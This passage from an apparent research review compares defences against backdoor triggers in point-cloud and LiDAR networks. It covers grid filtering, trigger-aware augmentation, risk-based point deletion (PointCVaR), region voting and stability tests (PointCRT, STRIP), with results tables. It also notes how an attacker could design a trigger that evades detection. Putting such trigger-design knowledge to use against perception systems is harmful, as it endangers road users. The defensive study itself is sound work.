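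If the points of the 1-meter spherical trigger are spread evenly, a 10-centimeter grid filter would merge most of the near-copies and cut the trigger from 1,000 points to an estimated 260. That is close to the number before copying, and in tests, uncopied triggers produced false cars only slightly less often than copied ones. The grid filter alone therefore probably wouldn't stop the attack.

The closest experiment on whole scenes again involves adversarial examples. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* added 164 points to each KITTI scene, all within 30 centimeters of existing ones. Outlier removal raised the average share of precision kept only from 81.9 to 83.6 percent, even though it should handle this kind of attack best. It lowered the share for four of the eight detectors, including PointPillars and SECOND. The added points may have been too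 close to real surfaces to stand out. Scaling the scene, which deletes no points, raised the average to 87.6 percent.

### Training against a known trigger

A defender who knows what kind of trigger to expect can apply similar changes to clean training samples and keep their correct labels. Gao and colleagues tested this against their own warp, using PointNet++ on ModelNet10. The defender knew the method but not the attacker's settings, and warped training objects with random rotations, enlargements and numbers of anchors.

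In the weaker version, the defender weighted all the anchors equally, and the attack still succeeded on 89.2 to 98.1 percent of inputs. With equal weights, clean objects never showed the bend that marks a poisoned one.

In the stronger version, the defender also used distance-based weights, so clean objects did bend. Success rates then ranged from 55.4 to 90.9 percent, depending on the range of random settings:

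| Random settings in training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5 degrees either way, enlargement of 1 to 5 times | 81.3–90.9% | 92.0–93.3% |
| Rotation up to 10 degrees either way, enlargement of 1 to 10 times | 55.4–79.8% | 91.7–93.1% |

The attacker used a 5-degree rotation and a fivefold enlargement. Those values are at the edge of the narrower range but well inside the wider one, which probably explains why the wider range worked better. Similarly, with ordinary rotations, a range that ended exactly at the trigger's angle gave little protection. This explanation is incomplete, because the number of anchors also affected the results without a clear pattern.

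Gao and colleagues emphasize that the attack still worked more than half the time. But this defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and they didn't test wider ranges. Their seven ordinary preprocessing steps reduced the success rate more, to 47.5 percent, so combining the two would be worth testing.

Ning and colleagues tried a similar defense, adding random noise to reflectance during training. On KITTI, it worked well only when the attacker shifted every point. They found the same pattern on ModelNet10, where they added the noise to surface normals. The attack succeeded on 73 to 82 percent of inputs when the trigger shifted 200 to 800 points, but only 39.3 percent when it shifted all of them.

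The results for fully shifted clouds weaken the conclusion that the defense is ineffective. The defense failed where the noise didn't resemble the trigger. Shifting a random subset of points in clean training samples might also defend against partial shifts, but this hasn't been tested. An attacker could then choose another pattern, which the defender would again have to guess.

### Deleting the points that the model relies on

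Outlier removal can also use the trained model to decide which points to delete. In *PointCVaR*, Li and colleagues assign each point a "risk", which measures how strongly a small change in that point's features would affect a score. The score combines the model's classification loss with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced. Most points have a low risk, and added noise tends to be among the few with a very high risk.

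The filter is then designed to minimize the average risk of the riskiest points while keeping a set share of the cloud. In practice, it sorts the points by risk and deletes the riskiest. One version deletes 8 percent of the points in a single pass. The other deletes 5 percent over 20 passes and recalculates the risks after each pass. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this removes two or three points per pass.

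The table shows how often backdoored networks correctly classified ModelNet40 objects that contained a ball trigger. The attacker had given the poisoned training samples the wrong labels, and the filters ran only on the test objects. PCT and GDANet are newer classifiers.

| Network | No filter | Random sampling | Statistical outlier removal | Risk, one pass | Risk, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
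| PointNet | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 85.7% |
| DGCNN | 4.1% | 61.4% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| PCT | 4.1% | 80.7% | 55.0% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| GDANet | 4.1% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

The repeated passes were essential for PointNet, probably because of max pooling. Most of the trigger points aren't critical, so they have almost no risk at first. Once the filter deletes the critical ones, their neighbors become critical, and therefore risky. A single pass can't detect these replacements. With five passes, PointNet's accuracy was 35.8 percent.

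Random sampling was a surprisingly good defense for the other three networks. When Gao and colleagues used it in training, the ball still succeeded on every input. Here, the networks had trained on complete balls and received thinned ones only in testing. This supports the idea that a network responds less reliably to a partial cluster if it has never trained on one. PointNet was again the exception, perhaps because a few remaining points could still supply the same maximum values.

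The method needs the trained model, and 20 passes take about 20 times as much computation as one. Clean accuracy with PointNet fell from 88.5 percent after one pass to 85 percent after 20. Other teams measured 89 to 90 percent for PointNet on the same dataset without a filter, though with different training recipes. The filter acts on inputs to a finished model, so the backdoor stays in the network.

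Li and colleagues tested this point-deletion defense against ball triggers on single objects from ModelNet40 and ShapeNet. It would probably be less effective against a trigger with no separate points to delete. Ning and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a related technique that also highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. It located a ball trigger, but with the reflectance trigger it highlighted points scattered over the whole object, much as it did on clean objects. Deleting 5 percent of the points would also leave most of such a trigger in place if the attacker had altered hundreds of points.

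### Combining predictions from parts of a cloud

Cropping can serve as a defense if the pipeline makes predictions from different parts of an object. *CloudFort* (2024) divides the cloud into regions and combines the predictions, and reports good results for classifiers. The approach makes sense for a ball trigger because the ball occupies a small part of the space, so predictions made without that part shouldn't show the backdoor's effect.

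The method's effectiveness depends on how it uses the regions. Suppose one of eight regions contains the trigger ball. If the classifier sees one region at a time, seven of its eight predictions are free of the trigger, but each is based on a fragment that may be hard to recognize. If it sees the object with a different region removed each time, the object is easy to recognize, but the trigger is present for seven of the eight predictions, so a simple majority vote would favor the attacker.

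The approach also depends on the trigger being local. A warp bends every region, and the deformation by Feng and colleagues still worked on most inputs when only half of its usual patches were present. Parsons and Li note that a street scene has no single label to vote on. A detector would first have to match boxes across several predictions, and dividing the scene could cut a pedestrian in half.

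### Looking for unusual stability

A defender can also use preprocessing to detect inputs that carry a trigger, rather than to remove the trigger. PointCRT, a method from 2023, damages an input to different degrees and treats it as suspicious if its predicted label is unusually stable. According to Ning and colleagues, the method assumes that a trigger strong enough to control the output will keep doing so when the rest of the object is badly damaged.

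Many ordinary inputs are stable too. PointNet loses less than four percentage points of accuracy when half of an object's points are missing. To recognize unusual stability, the defender needs to know how stable clean inputs normally are, and Parsons and Li point out that PointCRT requires clean reference samples. It doesn't require any knowledge of the trigger.

A ball that survives heavy sampling gets through the preprocessing pipeline, but this test could detect it because it is so robust. To avoid detection, the attacker needs a trigger that survives the pipeline's operations but breaks about as easily as an ordinary object under the test's operations.

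The reflectance trigger may meet both conditions. Ning and colleagues tried STRIP, an older method that mixes a suspicious input with several clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same. STRIP distinguished inputs with the ball from clean inputs. But mixing disrupted the reflectance trigger, so the labels varied as much as for clean inputs, even though this trigger had passed through all seven geometric steps.

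PointCRT was designed for classifiers, and adapting it to detectors would be difficult. When a scene is corrupted, boxes can move, merge or disappear, so the defender would need a new definition of a stable prediction. Distant pedestrians would be a particular problem, because their boxes may disappear when a few points are lost, whether or not a trigger is nearby.
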